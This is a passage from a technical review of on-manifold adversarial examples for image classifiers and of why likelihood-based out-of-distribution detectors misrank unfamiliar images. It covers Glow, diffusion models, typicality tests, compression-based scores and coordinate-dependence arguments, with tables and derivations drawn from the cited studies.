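The plots give a rough idea of the success rates. In an experiment that limited the straight-line length of the change, the axis for on-manifold success extends to about 3 percent on EMNIST, 10 percent on Fashion-MNIST and 40 percent on FONTS, while the axes for ordinary attacks extend to 100 percent. In another experiment, the search penalised large changes but set no fixed limit, and the on-manifold axes run from about 50 to 70 percent. If the axes reflect the actual rates, this search found errors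 on the learned manifold for more than half of the images, even on EMNIST, where test errors were only a few percent. The on-manifold success rate therefore depends heavily on how large a change the attacker can make.

Density offers little protection against such errors on FONTS. The six transformation numbers are uniformly distributed, so every combination within the permitted ranges is equally likely. A rule that scores letters by the density of these numbers could reject an error only by rejecting all other letters too, as with the points on a single sphere.

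In the learned models, latent codes follow a standard normal distribution, so their density does vary, but the main search could not change it much. Moving all ten numbers in a typical code away from zero by the full 0.3 lowers its density by a factor of about 17, and two randomly drawn codes often differ by more than that. Density in pixel space could behave differently because the decoder stretches some regions of the code space more than others.

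### Low test error and reachable errors

Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness is "essentially generalization". They argue that an on-manifold adversarial example has nonzero probability under the data distribution, so it is the kind of error that a test set measures. In support, they found that the success rate of on-manifold attacks and the test error fall together as the training set grows. The relationship was clear on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST.

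Every on-manifold adversarial example belongs to the error set E, and P could in principle produce something very close to it. But test error only estimates μ(E), and the success of an attack depends on how many ordinary images have a member of E within reach.

The error rate μ(E) and the share of codes at risk, meaning those in E or within an attacker's reach of it, can fall together and still differ by a large factor. Suppose images have ten-number codes with a standard normal distribution, and a classifier gets everything beyond a flat boundary wrong. An attacker who can change each number by up to 0.3 can move a code a distance of up to 0.95. If the boundary faces the direction that most favours the attacker, about 8.4 percent of codes are at risk when μ(E) is 1 percent, and about 0.28 percent when μ(E) is 0.01 percent. The more accurate classifier is harder to attack, as in the experiments,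 but its share of codes at risk is 28 times its error rate, compared with 8 times for the less accurate one. Errors scattered in many small patches could put far more codes at risk.

The experiments don't show what happens at very low error rates, because no network was trained on more than 40,000 images. On the concentric spheres, Gilmer and colleagues tested a network on 20 million points and it made no errors, but a search could still find on-manifold errors. These inputs can therefore fairly be called generalization errors, but a low test error doesn't guarantee that someone searching for them will fail.

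Better coverage of the manifold seems to help. Stutz and colleagues found that training networks with on-manifold adversarial examples significantly improved accuracy on ordinary FONTS images, especially when there were few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the learned models of the manifold were less faithful. The benefit largely returned when they replaced the learned models with simple transformations, such as rotation and scaling, chosen to make the images as hard as possible for the network to classify.

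### Errors that come from the decoder

This dependence on the quality of the model raises a serious objection. A learned decoder only approximates the manifold, so an image it produces may lie off the true manifold. The classifier may then fail because the image is slightly unnatural, which would make the error an off-manifold error found by a different method.

Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that their learned examples are, strictly speaking, not always part of the true manifold, and they show an irregular letter A as an example. They attribute the weaker relationship on Fashion-MNIST to altered images that weren't close enough to real errors. On CelebA, most of the on-manifold adversarial examples were not very realistic. When they measured distance to the manifold, they also found that altered images differed from real test images by an amount that reflected the quality of the decoder.

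This objection does not apply to the results on FONTS with the true generating program, except for the ambiguous letters. Those results show that trained networks can make reachable errors on a known image manifold. It is much less certain how common such errors are among photographs. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that the papers behind this line of work, including those by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell and by Stutz and colleagues, ran their experiments on synthetic data and small datasets.

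### Training against one kind of error doesn't remove the other

In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They attacked networks in pixel space and through the latent code of a generative model. Some networks had standard training, and others had trained on examples from one of the two attacks. The table gives the percentage of test images each network classified correctly.

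| Dataset | Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 98.82 | 3.92 | 10.74 |
| MNIST | On pixel attacks | 98.73 | 95.51 | 15.53 |
| MNIST | On latent attacks | 98.63 | 2.11 | 96.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 91.80 | 5.39 | 3.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | On pixel attacks | 80.72 | 50.18 | 8.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | On latent attacks | 78.93 | 3.21 | 26.66 |
| ImageNet | Standard | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
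| ImageNet | On pixel attacks | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 |
| ImageNet | On latent attacks | 78.10 | 0.03 | 27.53 |

Robustness to one attack hardly carries over to the other. On MNIST, a network trained on both attacks did nearly as well as the two specialised networks, with an accuracy of 95.70 percent under the pixel attack and 96.03 percent under the latent attack. On ImageNet it reached only 37.86 and 20.53 percent. Training on latent attacks raised ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, consistent with the claim by Stutz and colleagues, but lowered it by almost 13 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

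Xiao and colleagues claim that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones on both standard and adversarially trained networks. For standard training, their table supports this only on CIFAR-10. The comparison is also uneven, since the limits on the two attacks are in different units and a small change in the latent code can alter many pixels greatly. The table has no column for images that were encoded and decoded without an attack, so readers can't tell which errors come from the search and which come from the generator.

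For a fairer comparison, Xiao and colleagues gave both attacks the same limit on the Euclidean length of the change, but restricted each to a subset of each class's principal directions. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, changes along the 500 directions with the most variance reduced accuracy to 12 percent, and changes along the 500 with the least reduced it to 22 percent. They treat changes along the high-variance directions as on-manifold. This is a loose approximation, because the manifold is probably curved and, by Salvatore and colleagues' estimates, has closer to 20 dimensions than 500.

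The corresponding results for an adversarially trained network are hard to interpret. Xiao and colleagues report accuracies of 58.74 and 66.43 percent with 1,000 directions, but their conclusion would require the two figures to be swapped. Both accuracies are also lower than the 73.22 percent they report for the unrestricted attack, although restricting an attack can't make it stronger. They may have used different attack sizes.

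They also offer an explanation for why adversarial training neglects on-manifold errors, based on normally distributed data. In a simplified version of the training problem, adversarial training makes the model overestimate the variance λ along each principal direction by a factor of

$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{L\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac14 + \frac{1}{L\lambda}}$$

where L is larger for weaker attacks. With L = 1, the factor is 1.02 for a direction with variance 100 and 2.6 for a direction with variance 1. Training therefore adapts the model mostly to directions in which the data hardly vary, which are the ones that lead off the manifold. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern in the variances of attacked images.

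The loss in this analysis is the negative log-likelihood of the input under the model, not the number of wrong labels. The theorems therefore describe an attacker who makes inputs less likely, which is the change a density rule is designed to detect. They don't show that the resulting inputs are misclassified while still having ordinary density.

### Diffusion models as a stand-in for the manifold

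More recent studies approximate the manifold with diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) uses one to represent all the pictures of a particular object, such as a doll or an animal. The researchers chose an older type of model because it represents the probability of an image directly, whereas newer ones represent its probability given a text prompt. For most objects, they fine-tuned the model on five or six photographs and 30 more images that they generated. A model fitted to so few pictures may keep a search close to recognisable images of the object, but it is a weak basis for deciding which of them P could have produced.

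Diffusion models also don't provide a simple way to measure distance to the manifold. Some defences add noise to an input and use a diffusion model to remove it, which is meant to return an adversarial example to the manifold. If the model moved each image to the nearest natural one, the result should be close to the original. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet the cleaned images were about four to five times as far from the originals as the attacker's limit in straight-line distance, and 10 to 26 times as far when measured by the largest change to any pixel value. The cleaned image may still be on the manifold, since a natural image has many natural variations, so the distance the model moves an input doesn't measure how far the input was from the manifold.

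Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, report that adversarial examples are more likely to fool other networks when the search stays closer to the manifold. They approximate projection onto the manifold with methods ranging from resizing the image to applying a latent diffusion model, and acknowledge that the methods needing less computation only imitate the effect of a true projection. They report effects of the attack, such as how much the attacked networks' internal features shift, rather than distances to the manifold. If the finding holds for genuine on-manifold errors, it would weaken rejectors that look for disagreement among several networks, because the networks would more often be wrong on the same inputs.

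## Measurements: unfamiliar images that score higher than the training data

Nalisnick and colleagues, who found that density models fitted to CIFAR-10 give house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, also measured the size of the gap. Their main model was Glow, a normalizing flow, which is a generative model built from invertible steps. It turns an image x into an equally long list of numbers z = f(x), and training pushes these lists towards a standard normal distribution. The log-likelihood is the log-density of z plus a volume term, which measures how much f stretches the space around x:

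$$\log p(x) = \log p_z\big(f(x)\big) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The table gives the results in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of input values. A lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Trained on | Its training images | Its test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
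| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between test images and house numbers comes to about 3,300 bits, or a density ratio of about 10⁹⁹⁴ in favour of the house numbers. The gap between CIFAR-10 training and test images is only about 240 bits.

With α at 5 percent, the threshold lies near the bottom of the CIFAR-10 scores, so a typical house number passes easily. The histograms show that the whole set of SVHN scores is shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few extreme images can't explain the average. None of the ten CIFAR-10 labels is correct for a house number, so the classifier mislabels every one the rule accepts. Nobody altered these photographs to raise their likelihood, so this failure doesn't require an attacker.

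### Ruling out simpler causes

Nalisnick and colleagues also found this reversal on both pairs of datasets with a PixelCNN and with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. They found it with RealNVP, an earlier flow, as well. A Glow model trained on the celebrity photographs in CelebA gave house numbers a higher likelihood than the celebrity photographs. One trained on ImageNet gave house numbers a much higher likelihood than ImageNet pictures, and CIFAR-10 pictures a slightly higher one.

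Whether unfamiliar images score higher depends on the training dataset. A Glow model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers, as density-based rejection requires, and one trained on MNIST likewise gave FashionMNIST images a lower likelihood than MNIST images.

Nalisnick and colleagues also tested whether a single unlucky or overtrained model caused the gap. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models trained from different random starts left the gap almost unchanged. They then followed one model through training and found that the house-number images had the higher average likelihood throughout, so stopping early would not have helped.

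The volume term seemed a better explanation. House numbers had a slightly lower density of z than CIFAR-10 images, but their volume term was higher by more than enough to compensate. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore built a constant-volume Glow. They replaced the steps that rescale parts of the image with steps that only add to them, which made the volume term the same for every input. House numbers still had a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 training images.

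A uniform grey image had the highest likelihood under the ordinary Glow trained on CIFAR-10. It scored 0.589 bits per dimension, which is about 8,800 fewer bits in total than the average test image. An image of random pixels scored 15.773 bits per dimension, so a density rule would reject it.

### Why lower variance can raise the likelihood

Nalisnick and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on how much the pixels vary. Let Q be the distribution of unfamiliar images and p the model's density. Around a point x₀, the log-density is approximately

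$$\log p(x) \approx \log p(x_0) + g^{\top}(x-x_0) + \tfrac12 (x-x_0)^{\top}H(x-x_0)$$

where g is the gradient at x₀ and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Averaging this over Q and over P and subtracting removes the constant. If both distributions have mean x₀, the gradient term averages to zero as well. This leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_P[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[H(\Sigma_Q - \Sigma_P)\big]$$

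where Σ is the covariance matrix of each distribution. Near a peak, the log-density curves downwards, so data that vary less around the peak have a higher average.

On the standard bell curve, the second derivative of the log-density is −1 everywhere. Samples from a distribution with the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.5 therefore have an average log-density under that curve that is ½(1 − 0.25) = 0.375 nats higher than the curve's own samples have. Over 3,072 independent dimensions, the difference adds up to about 1,660 bits.

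For the constant-volume Glow, the volume term doesn't change with x and drops out of H. The derivation then reduces the effect of f to one factor a_c for each colour channel, computed from the network's weights. The pixel variances, added up over the 1,024 positions in an image, are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for the three channels of CIFAR-10 and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. With σ² as the variance of the normal distribution for z, the gap is

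$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{SVHN}}[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{CIFAR-10}}[\log p] \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\big[12.3\,a_1^2 + 6.5\,a_2^2 + 14.5\,a_3^2\big]$$

Squares can't be negative, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever weights the network learns. The predicted order stays the same if any other log-concave density (one whose logarithm never curves upwards) replaces the normal distribution. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance.

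The formula predicts that reducing the variance of images raises their likelihood, and moving every pixel value towards mid-grey did raise the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. Both datasets also vary less than ImageNet, which is consistent with their higher likelihoods under a model trained on ImageNet. An attacker might lower an image's contrast to offset the drop in likelihood that Song and colleagues measured for adversarial changes.

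The assumptions are much less convincing than the predictions:

- The expansion is accurate only near x₀, but most photographs look nothing like the average photograph.
- The means are only roughly equal. In some dimensions they differ by more than 30 of the 256 brightness levels.
- The derivation treats different pixels as uncorrelated, although neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values.
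- It sets the second derivatives of f to zero. In a constant-volume Glow, the amount added to one half of the values depends on the other half through a neural network, so f generally does curve.

If f didn't curve, the model would be a single multivariate normal distribution. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, object that the expansion already amounts to assuming this. They also point out that the expansion predicts a higher likelihood for the unfamiliar images even if the model fits the training distribution perfectly.

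The variance argument doesn't extend to the ordinary Glow, because the volume term there has second derivatives whose sign nobody has established. Nalisnick and colleagues cite the stable gap during training as support, but that measurement came from the ordinary Glow. The argument is probably best treated as a rule of thumb that happened to predict the right direction for several pairs of datasets.

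The log-concavity condition also matters. Kamoi and Kobayashi trained Glow on only the trousers and sneakers from FashionMNIST, and replaced the single-peaked distribution for z with one that had two separate peaks, one for each class. This raised the average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits from 1,372 to 2,680, so the digits became far less likely under the model.

In a two-dimensional example, flows were trained on two separate clusters and then used to score points that barely overlapped with either. The single-peaked model gave these points an average log-likelihood of −4.87, close to the −3.25 of the real data, while the two-peaked model gave them −40.11. The single-peaked model was clearly wrong, because the true density of those points was very low. Nobody can check the true density of photographs, so the high likelihood of house numbers could come from a poor fit or could persist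 under a perfect one.

### Which unfamiliar inputs pass

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, independently found the reversal between CIFAR-10 and SVHN with Glow. They report results as AUROC, which here is the probability that a random ordinary image has a higher likelihood than a random unfamiliar one. A perfect score is 1, guessing gives 0.5, and below 0.5 the unfamiliar images usually score higher.

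Their AUROC was 0.075 for house numbers, but it was much higher for other unfamiliar images. It was 0.756 for celebrity photographs, 0.938 for small ImageNet pictures and 1.00 for random noise. For CIFAR-10 images turned upside down it was 0.506, so the likelihood could hardly distinguish them from upright ones.

A VAE fitted to normal credit card transactions and tested on equal numbers of normal and fraudulent ones reached an AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.991 for a classifier trained on known fraud. Density can therefore help detect real wrongdoers, at least when they aren't trying to evade the density model.

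*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) repeated the measurement on ten pairs of datasets with a residual flow, a type of normalizing flow introduced in 2019. For a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the AUROC was 0.0256. The AUROC equals the share of unfamiliar images rejected, averaged over all values of α from 0 to 1, and that share can't fall as α rises. At an α of 5 percent, the rule therefore rejects at most 2.7 percent of SVHN images (0.0256/0.95), while random rejection would catch 5 percent. To reject half of the SVHN images, the operator would have to reject about 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images.

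The residual flow trained on FashionMNIST did not repeat one of the reversals that Nalisnick and colleagues originally found, in which Glow gave MNIST digits a higher likelihood than the clothes. Its AUROC on MNIST was 0.88. Kim and Yoon enlarged the images to 32 × 32 pixels and copied the grey values into three colour channels, which might account for some of the difference.

To test how easily the ranking changes, they also added random noise to the house numbers only and scored them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. Once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01, the AUROC was close to 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about 2.5 of 256 brightness levels, which is hard to see. Whether the rule accepts a photograph of a house number may therefore depend more on faint pixel noise than on what the photograph shows.

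### Diffusion models

Diffusion models generate better images than the flows in these experiments, so their likelihoods might be more reliable. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) tested the likelihood of diffusion models on 12 pairs of datasets. The table compares the AUROC for several of these pairs with the earlier results.

| Trained on | Tested on | Glow (Choi and colleagues) | Residual flow (Kim and Yoon) | Diffusion model (Javid and colleagues) |
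|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.075 | 0.026 | 0.545 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.756 | 0.635 | 0.599 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | – | 0.028 | 0.481 |
| CelebA | SVHN | – | 0.016 | 0.753 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | – | 0.582 | 0.507 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | – | 0.997 | 0.635 |
| SVHN | CelebA | – | 0.999 | 0.636 |

The diffusion models mostly avoid the severe reversal because they separate the datasets poorly in either direction. Their average over all 12 pairs was 0.584, not much better than guessing. After training on house numbers, they were far worse than the residual flow at the easy task of telling house numbers from other photographs.

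*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) reports that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 still gives SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10. This is the opposite direction from the 0.545 that Javid and colleagues measured. The two measurements may have used different models or different methods of computing the likelihood, which is less direct for a diffusion model than for a flow. On either result, a likelihood threshold would be a poor way to reject SVHN images.

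### Partly trained models

Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, trained Glow on five sets of colour images and found the known pattern. The models trained on CIFAR-10, CelebA, ImageNet and traffic signs assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to their own training data, while the model trained on house numbers mostly ranked the datasets correctly.

They then asked whether a model needs to finish training before it can detect unfamiliar images. Most of their tests scored images by the gradient of the likelihood instead of its value. This gradient measures how sensitive the likelihood is to small changes in each layer's parameters. They compared its size for each test image with its usual size on ordinary images, since an image unlike the training data should produce an unusual gradient.

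With this score, partly trained models often did as well as fully trained ones or better. A Glow trained on house numbers separated them from single ImageNet pictures with an AUROC of 0.983 after 10 passes through the data, but only 0.909 after 250. For CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the AUROC was 0.865 after 100 passes and 0.819 after 250. There were clear exceptions, such as a model trained on ImageNet that detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.895 after 40 passes and 0.999 when fully trained.

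Montazeran and Köthe give one comparison for plain likelihood, in which the AUROC of a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on traffic signs fell from 0.631 after 50 passes through the training data to 0.550 at the end of training. Even a detector with the higher AUROC would be weak. The earlier finding that early stopping couldn't prevent the reversal concerned house numbers, so the two results don't conflict.

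The advantage of partial training may also be smaller than it appears. Montazeran and Köthe considered ten stopping points and reported one for each training set and test setting. If they chose that point using results on the unfamiliar images, the comparison is biased towards the partly trained models. Many of the differences are also tiny, such as 0.9547 against 0.9546, and each AUROC is based on only 1,000 random images per dataset.

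An argument by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath has been used to explain why a model that fits the training data less well might detect unfamiliar images better. When the distributions of training images (P) and unfamiliar images (Q) overlap, the best score for telling them apart is the ratio of their densities, so a model whose score resembles this ratio can beat one that matches P exactly. But the argument doesn't show that stopping training early brings a model closer to the ratio. The ratio also depends on Q, which an operator usually doesn't know when deciding how long to train.

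## Why the scores mislead, and the proposed repairs

Most proposed repairs for the reversed likelihoods keep the fitted model and compute a different score from it. How well they work is therefore evidence about whether the fit or the density itself causes the reversal.

### Dense points that almost never occur

The densest point of a distribution can be one that the distribution practically never produces. Take the standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. Its log-density in nats is

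$$\log p(x) = -\frac{3072}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{\|x\|^2}{2}$$

The second term is zero at the origin. For a random draw, the squares of the 3,072 coordinates average about 1, so ‖x‖² is close to 3,072 and the log-density is about 1,536 nats lower than at the origin. Almost every draw still lands at a distance of 53 to 58 from the origin, and the probability that one lands within half the usual distance is below 10⁻⁴²⁴. The region near the origin contains almost no probability, despite its higher density, because its volume is so small.

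A density rule with α at 5 percent rejects only points farther than about 56.6 from the origin, so it accepts the origin. The typical set contains only points whose log-density is close to the average. Here that set is a thin shell of radius √3072, or about 55.4, so a rule that accepts only the typical set rejects the origin.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, conjectured that image models behave in the same way. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers a high likelihood, but never generates anything that looks like one. They therefore proposed rejecting inputs whose likelihood is too far from the average in either direction. For a batch of M inputs, their test computes

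$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m) \;-\; H\right|$$

where H is the average of −log p over the training images. To set the threshold, they drew 50 random batches of ordinary held-out images and took the 99th percentile of their values of ε̂. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar batches that the test rejected with Glow. It rejected at most 2 percent of ordinary batches.

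| Trained on | Tested on | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 |

Large batches are easier because averaging M scores shrinks their random variation by a factor of √M but leaves the difference between the datasets unchanged. Averaging helps little against an adversary who submits one harmful input among many ordinary ones, because in a batch of ten, that input moves the average by a tenth of its deviation.

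For single images, the best evidence comes from Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*. They scored each image by how far its log-likelihood was from the average, which is the same test with M = 1. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.083 with plain likelihood to 0.845. For celebrity photographs it fell from 0.621 to 0.458, because a two-sided test also rejects CIFAR-10 images with unusually high likelihoods. (Their comparison with other methods lists typicality at 0.420 for house numbers. That is the share of batches of two that the test rejected, not an AUROC, so it makes the test look worse than it is.)

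The typicality test still reduces an input to one number, and very different inputs can have the same number. In the normal distribution above, a point with one coordinate at 55.4 and all the others at zero lies exactly on the shell, so it passes the test, although in practice no draw will have a coordinate near 55. Similarly, a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST gave pictures of letters almost the same range of likelihoods as clothes, and the test rejected only 1 percent of batches of 25 letter images. An attacker who can adjust an input's likelihood could also aim for the average likelihood.

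Bhumika, Vidhya and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, try to avoid this by using many likelihoods instead of one. A probabilistic circuit builds a distribution from simpler distributions over subsets of the variables, and their test compares the average likelihood of each part. They report better detection than typicality on tabular data and MNIST, but this test also needs a batch.

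One result of the typicality test suggests that the scores mislead partly because the fitted models are imperfect. In theory, H should be the model's own entropy, which one can estimate from images the model generates. When Nalisnick and colleagues estimated H this way for the ImageNet model, they rejected 29 percent of house-number batches of two, down from 78 percent. A perfect model would generate images with the same likelihoods as real ones, so the two versions of the test would agree.

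### Simple images and shared backgrounds

The uniform grey image that Glow scored highest is about as simple as an image can be. To test whether simplicity raises the likelihood, Serrà and colleagues averaged images of random pixels over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single colour. The likelihood under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 rose steadily as the blocks grew.

They then measured an image's complexity by the size L(x) of its file after lossless compression, in bits per dimension. Across 12 datasets, the correlation between file size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10. File size alone, with no generative model, gave an AUROC of 0.077 for house numbers, almost the same as Glow's 0.083. Their repair subtracts the file size:

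$$S(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{d} - L(x)$$

Here d is the number of values in the image, and an image with a high S counts as unfamiliar. A compression program acts as a density model for images in general, since a file of k bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ᵏ. S is therefore low only if the trained model gives the image a higher probability than the compression program does. A plain image of a house number gets a high probability from both, so its simplicity no longer lowers S.

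With FLIF, a modern lossless format, the score raised Glow's AUROC to 0.950 for house numbers and from 0.621 to 0.863 for celebrity photographs. But the result can depend heavily on the compressor. A Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST digits had an AUROC of 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000, which is no better than guessing.

The results on harder datasets are also inflated, because Serrà and colleagues compared unfamiliar images with the model's training images. CIFAR-10 test images already had an AUROC of 0.618 against those training images, although the two sets should be indistinguishable. The AUROC of 0.736 for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, therefore overstates how well the score detects unfamiliar images.

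Ren, Liu and colleagues, in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), blame the background instead. Much of the likelihood of a handwritten digit comes from its many black pixels, which are easy to predict and have nothing to do with the digit. They train a second model p₀ on copies of the training images with randomly altered pixels, which damages the objects more than the general background statistics. If the background B and the foreground F of an image are independent under both models, then

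$$\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} = \log\frac{p(x_B)}{p_0(x_B)} + \log\frac{p(x_F)}{p_0(x_F)}$$

When both models fit the background equally well, the first term on the right vanishes and only the foreground affects the score. Serrà and colleagues point out that this equal fit is an extra requirement and that the method has two settings to tune. Ren and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.997 for FashionMNIST against MNIST and 0.912 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers.

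Choi and colleagues proposed WAIC, the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion. It uses several separately trained models and subtracts their disagreement from their average score:

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

WAIC assumes that models disagree more about inputs unlike their training data. Choi and colleagues used it to separate CIFAR-10 from house numbers and reported an AUROC of 1.000. Nalisnick and colleagues couldn't reproduce this with five Glow models. The scores of house numbers overlapped with or exceeded those of CIFAR-10 images, and neither a different optimiser nor early stopping changed that. WAIC's success may therefore depend on details of training that nobody has identified.

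### The same data in different coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the density rule has a deeper problem, which would remain even if the model knew P exactly. The density at a point depends on the coordinates used to describe the data, and the choice of coordinates is partly arbitrary. One can record the same photograph as pixel brightnesses, as their logarithms, or in any other form from which the pixels can be recovered. If f converts one description into another, then in one dimension

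$$p_{f(X)}\big(f(x)\big) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

Wherever f stretches the data, the density falls, and wherever f squeezes them together, it rises.

One choice of f is the cumulative distribution function F, which gives the probability that a draw is at most x. Its slope F′(x) is the density p(x), so in the new coordinate u = F(x) the density is p(x)/p(x) = 1 everywhere. Under the standard normal distribution, x = 0 has density 0.4 and x = 5 has density 0.0000015. They become u = 0.5 and u = 0.9999997, both with density 1. F is invertible, so the change of coordinate loses no information, but a density threshold can no longer separate the two points. The typicality test also fails, because every point now has exactly the average log-density.

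A second change of coordinates reverses the ranking. Stretching the middle 5 percent of the u-axis (values of x within 0.063 of zero) by a factor of ten lowers the density there to 0.1 and leaves it at 1 elsewhere. A density rule with α at 5 percent now rejects exactly the values closest to the centre of the original bell curve and accepts x = 5.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that this works in any number of dimensions. For a positive density p on a convex region, and any continuous score s that stays above some positive number, they construct coordinates in which the density at every point equals s. They only need to change one coordinate:

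$$f_D(x) = \int_0^{x_D} \frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt$$

The slope of f in this direction is p/s, so dividing p by it leaves s. They also prove that, in two or more dimensions, one can swap the densities of any two points without changing the overall distribution. So it doesn't help to require coordinates in which the data follow a standard normal distribution, as the codes of a normalizing flow are supposed to.

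Density can mislead a detector even in ordinary pixel coordinates, which nobody chose in order to sabotage it. Pixel values also depend on choices about sensors, brightness curves and resizing. Le Lan and Dinh describe a picture made almost entirely of near-black shades, with about one white pixel in a thousand and one pixel in ten thousand of a particular dark grey. A viewer would pick out the white pixels as unusual. But the white pixels are nearly identical to one another, while the black ones are spread over a range of shades a thousand times larger, so the two groups have the same density and a density rule singles out only the dark grey.

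The theorem proves that when pixel density works, the reason must include some fact about pixels and about harmful inputs, not only about P. It doesn't prove that pixel density is a bad guide for photographs.

### What a ratio of densities requires

This objection does not apply to a ratio of two densities, because a change of coordinates divides both by the same factor, which cancels. For example, if the first density is a standard normal and the second is a background normal also centred on zero but five times as wide, the ratio of the first to the second is 5 at x = 0 and about 0.00003 at x = 5. In the coordinate u, the first density is 1 at both points, while the background density is 0.2 at the first point and about 33,000 at the second, so the ratios stay the same.

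Using the ratio requires choosing a background distribution, which amounts to guessing where unfamiliar inputs come from. Le Lan and Dinh note that Bishop already interpreted his density rule this way, with a uniform background. Under that interpretation, thresholding p̂(x) is the best possible test against inputs spread evenly over all pixel values. Such inputs look like static, which density models do detect almost perfectly, but images of house numbers look nothing like static.

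The compression score and the method of Ren and colleagues are also ratios. The first uses a general image compressor as its background, and the second uses a model of altered images. Even the right background doesn't remove the limits that apply when P and Q overlap.

### Is the model wrong, or the density?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021), reach the opposite diagnosis. They agree that some assumption about Q is necessary, and show that no method is guaranteed to beat chance without one. For any rejection rule, Q could be P restricted to the inputs the rule accepts, in which case the rule rejects a share α of ordinary inputs and none from Q.

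They find it natural to assume that P never produces the unfamiliar images. Then the true density at an image of a house number is zero in every coordinate system, and a perfect density model would reject it. Real models give these images a high likelihood, so under this assumption their density estimates must be wrong.

Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the two datasets are disjoint. They point out that adding even the slightest normally distributed noise to the images makes every density positive everywhere. This is true, but the density at a house number can still be far too low to pass any threshold. If the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level, and the nearest image that P could otherwise produce differs from the house number by ten levels per value, the noise lowers the log-density there by about 153,600 nats, compared with about 1,536 for an ordinary noisy image.

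Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the reversal without assuming a bad model. The average log-likelihood of data from Q under a model p̂ splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log \hat p(x)] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,\hat p) - H(Q)$$

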